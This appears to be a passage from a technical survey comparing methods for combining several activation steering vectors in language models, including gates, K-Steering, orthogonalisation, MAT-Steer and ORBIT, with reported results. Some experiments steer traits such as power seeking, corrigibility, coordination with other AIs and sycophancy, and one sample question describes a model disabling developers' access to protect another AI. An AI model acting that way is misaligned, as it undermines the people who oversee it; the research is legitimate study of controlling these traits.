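The gain fell sharply from one vector to two in most rows. The average across tones can also hide a loss in one of them. With two tones on Llama-3.2-3B, the worse of the two fell by 0.08 points on average, and with three tones the worst fell by 0.99.

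Geometry probably explains only part of the decline. Some targets also conflict in meaning, since an answer can hardly be both extremely brief and full of academic detail. The scoring may also have changed with the number of targets. For tones on Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered model's average rose from 3.80 with one target to 5.22 with three, even though the combinations include each tone equally often. Rating several tones at once may have led the judge to give higher scores.

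### Whether cosines predict side effects

If cosines predicted interference well, a user could check which vectors are safe to combine without running the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj tested a related prediction, which is whether the cosine between two vectors indicates how steering with one changes the other's behaviour. This change is

T(i→j) = B_j with vector i added − B_j without steering

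where B_j is the average probability of the answer that shows behaviour j. Seven behaviours give 42 ordered pairs. Raj tested them at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements, all at a relative strength of 0.20.

The rank correlation between cosine and transfer averaged 0.29 over the 28 combinations of model and depth, and ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 across the four models. Raj recalculated the average for all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven behaviour labels to the vectors, and no other assignment gave a correlation as high. The relationship is therefore weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

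When Raj compared only the sizes, without their signs, the correlation fell to 0.04. The cosine gives some indication of whether a vector will raise or lower another behaviour, but almost no indication of how much. The size of the change depended more on depth and was largest near a depth of 0.42.

The approximation used earlier for a single vector helps to explain the weak correlation. A small shift of magnitude m along vector i changes the score for behaviour j by about

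m × g_j(h) · u_i

where g_j(h) is the gradient of that score. The cosine between the two steering vectors is u_j · u_i, which predicts the change well only if the gradient points along u_j. A mean difference often doesn't match the direction to which later layers respond most. The cosine is also the same in both directions, whereas sycophancy steering could change refusal a great deal while refusal steering hardly changes sycophancy.

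Raj added only one vector at a time, so the experiment measures each vector's side effects rather than interference between two vectors. Because later layers are nonlinear, adding two vectors together could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

### Adding each vector at its own layer

An early remedy was to add each vector at a different place in the model. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, first merged several vectors into one, which had a substantial effect in the intended direction only for myopia. Adding the vectors separately steered both myopia and wealth seeking reliably, but had smaller and less reliable effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views. They suggest that separate addition works better because it disturbs the activation pattern of each behaviour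 less.

Vectors added at different layers still combine. For example, the residual stream carries a vector added at layer 6 up to layer 14, where it combines with any vector added there. But using different layers lets each vector start where it works best, and only the first vector affects the layers in between.

Kang and colleagues tested this approach on their four Llama and Qwen models, using the layers described earlier for language, conciseness and a safety-related behaviour. They chose each vector's strength by testing it alone, then used the same strength in the combinations. The method needs no training beyond building the vectors, which took 260 examples per language, 520 for the safety-related behaviour and 540 prompt pairs for conciseness. They scored each combination by taking the harmonic mean of the success rates for its attributes and the relevance of the response.

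| Combination | Average compared with prompting | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language and the safety-related behaviour | Higher on all four models | Widest across languages on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Language and conciseness | Generally lower | Greater than for the first pair on every model |
| All three | Higher on all four models | Greater than for either pair |

Steering's wins over prompting are less impressive than they look, because the models often refused prompts for the safety-related behaviour, as developers train them to do. Prompting generally did better on language and conciseness, which make a fairer comparison because models readily follow an instruction to write briefly in German.

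The experiment also doesn't show that separate layers are necessary, because Kang and colleagues did not compare their set-up with adding the same vectors at one layer. In the three-way combination, the vectors for conciseness and the safety-related behaviour shared a layer.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly at right angles to combine well. The cosines between their three kinds of vector were close to zero, except that the language and conciseness vectors had a slightly positive cosine at late layers, and this pair combined less consistently. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the safety-related vector hurt language steering only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosines with it. This evidence is indirect because those cosines compare vectors computed at the same late layer, whereas the researchers added the language vector at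 layer 12 of 64 and the safety-related vector at layer 28.

### Gates that set each strength

Another remedy keeps the directions fixed and learns how strongly to apply them. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, add each vector at every layer, with a coefficient that depends on the current activation:

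α = w · h + b

where w is a trained list of weights and b a trained number, separate for each layer and attribute. The operation for several attributes is then

h ← h + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

with each coefficient computed from the same h. Unlike the DSAS gate described earlier, whose value lies between 0 and 1, this gate can make a coefficient negative or arbitrarily large. It also learns from the text the model should produce, not from labels for desired and undesired activations.

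Each attribute has its own gate, trained for 32 steps on 60 example responses, with another 20 for validation. Training makes the example responses more probable, while a penalty discourages the coefficient from straying far from a constant that already works, so that the gate doesn't switch itself off. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, one attribute needs about 131,000 trained parameters. Each steering direction requires a further 900 positive and 900 negative examples.

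A gate trained alone has not been trained on activations that another vector has shifted. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore retrain the gates for a combination with all its vectors active, starting from the values learned separately. Starting from random values instead lowered the average score by 11 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 9 on Llama-3.2-3B.

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, nine languages and seven behaviours, including humour, formality and truthfulness. Steering each behaviour in two opposite directions gave 126 combinations of language, behaviour and direction. The scores are harmonic means, in per cent, averaged over the models.

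| Method | One attribute | Language and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | – | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | – | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | – | 43.2 |

A pair must satisfy two targets, so scores would probably fall somewhat from the first column to the second even without interference. But with the same directions, gates trained together scored 18 points higher than gates trained separately, so much of the loss with separate gates came from poorly coordinated strengths. With 108 combinations of three attributes, jointly trained gates still scored at least 80% on every model.

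The directions in this study also had low cosine similarities with one another, yet constant strengths worked poorly, so near-orthogonality alone does not ensure that vectors combine well. Unlike the set-up of Kang and colleagues, this study's added constant vectors at every layer, so the total shift could build up through the model. The constant strengths came from tests of single attributes, and retuning them for each pair might have narrowed the gap.

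The gates also preserved more of the models' knowledge than constant vectors did. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 31%, accuracy averaged over two Llama models was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant vectors. With three attributes, the gates scored 61.2% and the constant vectors 39.2%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the coefficients of two separately trained gates had the same sign at 71% of layers and tokens, compared with 39% after joint training. So after joint training, one gate often added its vector while the other subtracted its own, even though the user wanted both attributes. The gates had learned to use the vectors in whatever way made the example text more probable, which does not always mean pushing toward the named attribute.

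Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the length of the combined shift, divided by the sum of the separate lengths, rose from 0.765 to 0.793. They interpret this as less cancellation, but it could instead mean that the gates used less equal strengths. For two vectors at right angles, which do not cancel, the ratio is 0.71 when both have the same magnitude and 0.79 when one is three times as large as the other.

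The ablations test the penalty and the starting point of the joint training, but do not replace the steering directions with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the directions and how much from training the gates to produce the desired text. Joint training must also be repeated for every new combination, although each one needs few examples.

### Following the gradient of a joint classifier

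K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replaces the fixed vectors with a direction computed for each activation. The researcher trains one small neural network to recognise all the attributes from an activation. During generation, the method calculates how to change the current activation to raise the network's scores for the desired attributes:

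h ← h + α∇F(h)

where F combines those scores and ∇F is its gradient. The method can also lower the score for an unwanted attribute.

A single gradient accounts for all the attributes at once, so following it can avoid raising one score while lowering another. The direction can also differ between activations because the network is nonlinear. With a linear classifier, the gradient would always be a weighted sum of the same few vectors, and much of the advantage over ordinary steering would disappear.

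Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with an average of difference-of-means vectors, subtracting the vector for any attribute to avoid. Their recipe for these vectors creates interference by itself. For each label, the negative examples are prompts for any of the other labels. If μₖ is the mean activation for label k and there are L equally common labels, the vector is

vₖ = μₖ − (average of the other L − 1 means)

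The vectors for all L labels add up to zero, because each label's mean appears once with a weight of 1 and L − 1 times with a weight of −1/(L − 1). If there are five vectors of equal length and every pair has the same cosine, that cosine is −0.25. If each has length 1, adding two of them moves the activation 0.75 units along each, adding three moves it 0.5 units along each, and adding all five leaves the activation unchanged. Using negatives that are neutral or specific to each attribute would avoid this cancellation.

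The researchers measured success with a second classifier, which reads the activations at the model's last layer. It had the same design and training procedure as the steering classifier but was trained on separate data. This similarity could favour K-Steering if both classifiers respond to the same features and those features have little to do with the text. To check the scores, they used a judge model on the combinations where the two methods differed most. They caution that differences below 10%, which were common with three attributes, may be harder to see in the text.

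Later comparisons by other groups were unfavourable to K-Steering. In the tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, it raised the average score for single attributes by at most 0.79 points out of 10. With two or three attributes, it changed the score by between −0.28 and 0.13 points, and it did worse than plain addition in every comparison except one, where the two methods were within 0.01 points of each other. With all five tones on Llama-3.1-8B, K-Steering scored 4.15 and plain addition scored 4.58, and K-Steering's text was less coherent.

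K-Steering also came last in the comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues, but their appendix describes their version as using a linear classifier. If that description is accurate, the 43.2% result is little evidence of how well the nonlinear method works. Both groups also tested K-Steering as a baseline for their own methods.

The classifier needs labelled activations for every attribute, and adding an attribute means training it again. Ghasemi and colleagues used a three-layer network with 128 hidden units and trained it for five passes through the data. They note that calculating a gradient for every token takes more computation than adding vectors. For three attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, one pass through such a network takes about 540,000 multiplications, compared with 12,000 to scale three vectors. Both numbers are tiny compared with the computation in a model with 8 billion parameters, so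 retraining is likely to be the greater burden.

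## Making vectors orthogonal before combining them

When two steering vectors have a large cosine similarity, adding either one also moves the activation along the other. A user can remove this overlap by changing the vectors, or the coordinates in which they are applied, before combining them. This takes only linear algebra, without training gates or a joint classifier.

### Removing the overlap from one vector

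The Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps the first vector and subtracts from the second its component along the first:

u₂′ = u₂ − (u₁ · u₂)u₁

Making a second steering vector orthogonal to the first means removing the first vector's direction from it, just as one would remove a topic direction. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the remaining part of the second has length √(1 − c²).

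In Llama 2 7B Chat, Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for power seeking and for coordination with other AIs. The unit vectors u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.87, 0.49) have this cosine. Subtracting 0.87u₁ from u₂ makes it orthogonal to u₁ but leaves (0, 0.49), only 49% of its original length. At a cosine of 0.3, 95% would remain, so making vectors orthogonal matters mainly when they overlap strongly.

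Adding u₂′ no longer moves the activation along u₁, but it moves it only 0.24 units along the original u₂, or 0.49 units after rescaling u₂′ to length 1. Adding u₁ still moves the activation 0.87 units along u₂, because u₁ has not changed. The result also depends on which vector comes first. Starting with u₂ leaves u₂ unchanged and reduces u₁ to (0.24, −0.43), about 60 degrees from its original direction.

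The remaining part is also a noisier estimate. In the difficult case from the earlier table of sampling errors, 250 pairs gave a cosine of 0.97 with the true vector. Gram–Schmidt halves the length of the true vector but removes almost none of the error, because the error is nearly orthogonal to u₁. The cosine therefore falls to about 0.90, even if u₁ contains no error.

### Treating the vectors alike

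Symmetric orthogonalisation changes all the vectors by similar amounts. If U is a matrix whose columns are the unit-length steering vectors, the new vectors are the columns of

U(UᵀU)^(−1/2)

where UᵀU is the table of cosines between the vectors. The result is the set of perpendicular unit vectors closest to the originals in total squared distance. Vectors with a cosine of 0.87 are 30 degrees apart, so each one turns by another 30 degrees to make a right angle. Each new vector then has a cosine of 0.86 with its own original and 0.50 with the other. Neither trait has priority, but adding either new vector still moves the activation half a unit along the other original.

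A user who wants exact positions along the original vectors can set them all at once:

h ← h + U(UᵀU)⁻¹(t − Uᵀh)

Here Uᵀh lists the activation's current positions along the vectors, and t lists the target positions. The formula works as long as no vector is a weighted sum of the others. It sets all the positions at once, so the order of the vectors doesn't matter. Setting one position at a time, as in the single-vector case, means each step can change the position set by the previous step. The table shows an example with two vectors whose cosine similarity is 0.87. The activation starts at position 0 along both, and the targets are 1 and −1.

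| Method | Position along u₁ | Position along u₂ | Magnitude of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set u₁, then u₂ | −0.63 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Set u₂, then u₁ | 1 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Set both jointly | 1 | −1 | 3.9 |

Setting the positions one after the other leaves the first trait's position on the wrong side of zero. Setting them together reaches both targets, but the shift is 3.5 times as large, which could make the text worse.

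### A change of basis

Ogasawara and colleagues use a related method that sets different coordinates:

1. Scale each difference-of-means vector to length 1.
2. Split the activation into a part r at right angles to all the vectors and a weighted sum of the vectors, h = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …
3. Shift and rescale each weight so that the negative mean for that trait lies at −1 and the positive mean at 1.
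4. Set the rescaled weights to the chosen strengths, undo the rescaling, and rebuild the activation with the same r.

In practice, they use the ends of each trait's steerable interval instead of the two means. The weights are z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀh, and they give an efficient way to compute these without inverting a matrix as wide as the residual stream.

A shift along u₁ changes only the first weight, so the traits can be set in any order. But it also changes the position along u₂ if the two vectors aren't orthogonal. Suppose h = u₁ + 2u₂ and the cosine between u₁ and u₂ is 0.87. Lowering the first weight from 1 to −1 leaves the second at 2, but the position along u₂ falls from 2.87 to 1.13. If later layers use that position to determine the second trait, the trait has still changed a great deal.

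The two methods therefore differ most when the user wants one trait and not the other. Weights of 1 and −1 give u₁ − u₂, which lies at positions of only 0.13 and −0.13. The two vectors mostly cancel, so the shift has a magnitude of 0.51 instead of 3.9.

The change of basis has no effect on plain addition. Adding a to the first weight gives

r + (z₁ + a)u₁ + z₂u₂ + … = h + au₁

which is the same as adding au₁ in the original coordinates. Any improvement must therefore come from setting the weights instead of adding to them, or from some further step. Setting a weight doesn't change the direction of the shift either, since the activation still moves along u₁. It changes only the distance.

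### Results on overlapping traits

Ogasawara and colleagues tested five pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, drawn from power seeking, coordination, corrigibility and wealth seeking. The steering vectors in each pair had a cosine similarity between 0.62 and 0.87. The researchers measured each trait in turn, again using the average logit difference between the two answers as the score.

They measured sensitivity by fixing the strength of one trait, varying the strength of the other from −2 to 2, and taking the standard deviation of the first trait's score. They averaged this over strengths of the first trait from −2 to 2. They also measured the range, which is how far the first trait's score could move as its strength went from −1 to 1 with the other trait's strength fixed. A good method has low sensitivity and a large range.

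| Measure | Addition | Setting | Orthogonal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.51 | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 0.83 |
| Range of score, other trait at −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range of score, other trait at 1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Range in share of answers, other trait at −1 | 24 points | 23 points | 33 points |
| Range in share of answers, other trait at 1 | 15 points | 25 points | 28 points |

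Orthogonal setting did much better than addition, but ordinary setting, which skips the orthogonalisation, gave most of the same improvement in logit scores. Its sensitivity, averaged over the two orders in which the traits can be set, was 0.67, compared with 0.83 for orthogonal setting. With ordinary setting, whichever trait was set first lost some of its control to the other. Ordinary setting could also leave one trait almost fixed. With the other trait at −1, the range for coordination was 0.22 with ordinary setting and 1.54 with orthogonal setting, while the range for corrigibility was 7.32 and 6.64 respectively.

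The vectors for wealth seeking and myopia had a cosine of only 0.028, so orthogonalising them could change very little. The sensitivity of wealth seeking still fell from 0.57 with addition to 0.21–0.23 with either kind of setting.

Setting may show lower sensitivity partly because it shifts activations less. Before any adjustment to the steerable interval, raising the strength from −1 to 1 moves an activation by twice the distance between the class means under addition, but only by that distance under setting. Varying the second trait over the same strengths would then disturb the first trait less because the second trait moves less. Smaller shifts cannot explain the larger ranges, so the ranges are better evidence for setting on these pairs.

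The free-text results favour orthogonalisation more clearly. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly responses showed each trait, from 0 to 10, for three of the overlapping pairs. Depending on the strength of the other trait, the average range was 1.95 to 2.79 with addition and 2.24 to 3.29 with orthogonal setting, but only 0.09 to 0.16 with ordinary setting. Ogasawara and colleagues describe these results as roughly similar to the multiple-choice ones but do not explain why ordinary setting almost completely failed.

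In Qwen3 8B, the advantage of orthogonal setting over addition was inconsistent. With the other trait at −1, the average range of the logit score was 0.69 with orthogonal setting and 0.54 with addition. With the other trait at 1, the average range was 0.38 with orthogonal setting and 0.62 with addition.

### Warmth without sycophancy

A therapy chatbot should be warm without agreeing with everything the user says. To test whether steering could separate these traits, Ogasawara and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth. They required the facts, advice and degree of agreement to stay the same at every level. They built the warmth vector from the warmest and coldest answers.

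The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, "orthogonal" addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonal setting | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Orthogonal setting left the model 13 points warmer than plain addition did at the same level of sycophancy, but still 18.5 points less warm than without steering.

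The result for "orthogonal" addition is puzzling, because adding to the weights is identical to plain addition. The paper does not define this variant, but its appendix describes removing the sycophancy trait from warmth, which suggests a step like Gram–Schmidt. If the two vectors have positive cosine similarity, that step would reduce movement along the original warmth vector, so it does not obviously explain the increase in warmth.

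The traits may have remained linked because of the data. Even after orthogonalisation, the average activations for sycophantic and cold answers were close together, and few training examples were both warm and free of sycophancy. For the 503 prompts that called for contradicting the user's belief, a model reviewer found no answer that endorsed it, so the warm answers did not openly flatter the user. Answer length was less well controlled, since the warmest answer was longer than the coldest for 79.5% of prompts.

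### A penalty for overlapping vectors

MAT-Steer learns vectors that overlap less in the first place. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, use the operation

h ← h + g₁(h)v₁ + g₂(h)v₂ + …

and then scale the activation back to its original length. Each gate gₜ(h) lies between 0 and 1, as in DSAS. Training brings the distribution of steered negative activations close to that of the positive ones. It also discourages the gates from opening on positive examples, or from opening too often on negative ones. A further penalty adds up the squared cosines between all the vectors:

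sum over pairs of cos(vₛ, vₜ)²

A pair with a cosine of 0.87 contributes 0.76, while a pair with a cosine of 0.3 contributes 0.09. The researchers chose a penalty instead of an exact constraint because related traits may work better with some overlap.

With one set of vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, MAT-Steer raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on ToxiGen and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. Removing the orthogonality penalty lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.3 points. Removing either of the terms that train the gates to leave suitable activations alone lowered it more, by 4.6 points for the term that protects positive examples and 3.9 for the sparsity term. The results without each term are reported only for TruthfulQA, so it is unclear whether the penalty reduced the side effects of steering one trait on another.

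Ogasawara and colleagues compared their method with these published results because they could not reproduce the data split or adapt the code. The table shows each study's improvement over its own unsteered model, in percentage points.

| Method | BBQ | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Steer | 8.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Orthogonal setting | 10.0 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary setting | 12.5 | 7.0 | 21.0 |

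These gains are not comparable between studies because the unsteered ToxiGen score was 48.1% in one and 89.0% in the other. A 6-point gain from 89% removes more than half of the remaining errors. In the newer study, ordinary setting did better than the orthogonal version on all three datasets.

### One rotation in a shared subspace

ORBIT, the rotation method from Ghasemi and colleagues, uses two axes for each trait: the mean difference, and the first principal component of the displacements, made perpendicular to the mean difference. A matrix decomposition then finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the axes of all the traits. If E is the matrix with these vectors as columns, the part of an activation h in the shared subspace is p = EEᵀh.

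A gate measures how far the activation lies on the wrong side of zero for each trait:

gₖ = max(0, −h · uₖ)

The method adds the trait directions in proportion to their gates, scales the sum to a unit vector q, and points the whole of p along it:

h ← h − p + ‖p‖q

If all the gates are zero, the activation stays the same. Like Angular Steering, ORBIT works on the normalised copies of the activations in every layer. It can also add the mean-difference vectors, multiplied by the same gates and one tuned coefficient, which the researchers call a boost.

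The perpendicular basis does not make the traits themselves perpendicular, because q is still a sum of the original directions. With equal gates, if two directions have a cosine of 0.46 with each other, q has a cosine of 0.85 with each of them, but only 0.52 if their cosine is −0.45. The gate can also remove a trait that is already present in the activation. Suppose two traits are perpendicular and p = (−0.1, 5). Only the first gate is open, so the rotation changes p to (5, 0) and removes the second trait from that input, although the residual stream still carries it.

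ORBIT still outperformed plain addition in most of the tests. The table compares ORBIT's average increase in the judge's score (out of 10) with the increase from addition given in the previous section.

| Model and targets | Two, addition | Two, ORBIT | Three, addition | Three, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, traits | 0.74 | 2.27 | 0.41 | 1.83 |
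| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 0.93 | 1.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, traits | 0.03 | 1.78 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits | 0.58 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 1.97 |

ORBIT's advantage was large for traits and small for tones, and it did slightly worse in two cases when steering toward three tones. On Llama-3.2-3B, the worst of the three tones fell as far with ORBIT as with plain addition. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer barely changed the trait scores. It raised the average for two traits from 1.42 to 1.51, while ORBIT reached 3.08. Ghasemi and colleagues ran MAT-Steer as a baseline for their own method.

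Much of the improvement seems to come from the boost. On pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone, and 3.51 with rotation and the default-size boost. ORBIT also acts at every layer, while the baseline adds vectors at only one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the shared subspace contributes.

The researchers tried to isolate that contribution by combining separate rotations for each trait. In one variant, they kept only the part of each update perpendicular to the previous trait's plane, much like Gram–Schmidt. When they steered Llama-3.2-3B toward empathy and sycophancy, this variant raised empathy from 6.75 to between 7.25 and 7.56, depending on the order, but left sycophancy at about 2. ORBIT reached 8.75 and 3.44. They attribute ORBIT's higher scores to the shared subspace, but do not say whether ORBIT included the boost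 in this test.

### Whether the dot product measures the right overlap

All of these methods measure overlap with the ordinary dot product, but a model's predictions don't determine the dot products between its activations. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final activation h with that token's output vector γ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that replacing γ with Aγ and h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every prediction unchanged. This replacement can change the angles between activations, so two steering vectors that were perpendicular before it can overlap afterward.

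Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product that makes the vectors for two concepts perpendicular if the concepts are causally separable. This means that either concept can vary while the other stays fixed, as with a word's gender and its language. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the goal as steering one concept without changing the output probabilities for the other.

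*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) estimates the measure for two output vectors as γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′, where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Activations transform in the opposite way, so the corresponding measure for two steering vectors is vᵀΣv′.

Suppose the output vectors have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 1. The steering vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular by the ordinary dot product, but their causal inner product is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives a cosine of 0.6. For (1, 2) and (1, −2), the ordinary cosine is −0.6 and the causal cosine is 0. Gram–Schmidt with the ordinary dot product would therefore leave the first pair unchanged, even though they aren't causally orthogonal, and would alter the second pair unnecessarily.

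It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are almost perpendicular even by the ordinary dot product. Random vectors are also almost perpendicular, so unrelated concepts are a weak test of either measure. The causal inner product, like Park and colleagues' other formal results, applies only to the last layer.

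Plain addition avoids the problem of choosing an inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that computing a mean difference requires no inner product, but computing a cosine does. Setting an activation's coordinates along the trait vectors also requires one, because the dot product determines how much of the activation is attributed to each trait.

### Perpendicular vectors can still interact

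Even with the right measure, perpendicular vectors can affect each other through the nonlinear layers that follow. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) and a later layer multiplies its two entries. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the product at 0, but adding both raises it to 1.

The results for wealth seeking and myopia are consistent with this. The two vectors barely overlap, with a cosine of 0.028, yet varying the strength of myopia under plain addition made the wealth-seeking score vary with a standard deviation of 0.57. The weak correlation between cosine and transfer in the previous section also suggests that the angle between two vectors explains only part of how they interact. Perpendicular vectors can even control the same behaviour. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all influence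 refusal.

### What the shared part contains

Removing the overlap between two vectors helps only if the overlap is unwanted. At a cosine of 0.87, the overlap accounts for 76% of the second vector's squared length. It might come from the question format, and removing it would then be an improvement. But it could also be part of both power seeking and coordination with other AIs. For example, one coordination question asks whether the model would disable developers' access to protect another AI, which is also an exercise of power.

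Related concepts often share such a component. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that, in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, the vector for a specific concept is roughly the vector for its broader category plus a nearly perpendicular part. If "dog" has this structure, removing "animal" from it leaves only what distinguishes dogs from other animals. Adding the remainder might produce details typical of dogs without any clear reference to an animal.

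A user can check this by steering with the shared component and the remainder separately, at the same magnitude. If only the shared component produces the second behaviour, orthogonalisation has removed the part of the vector that produces it.
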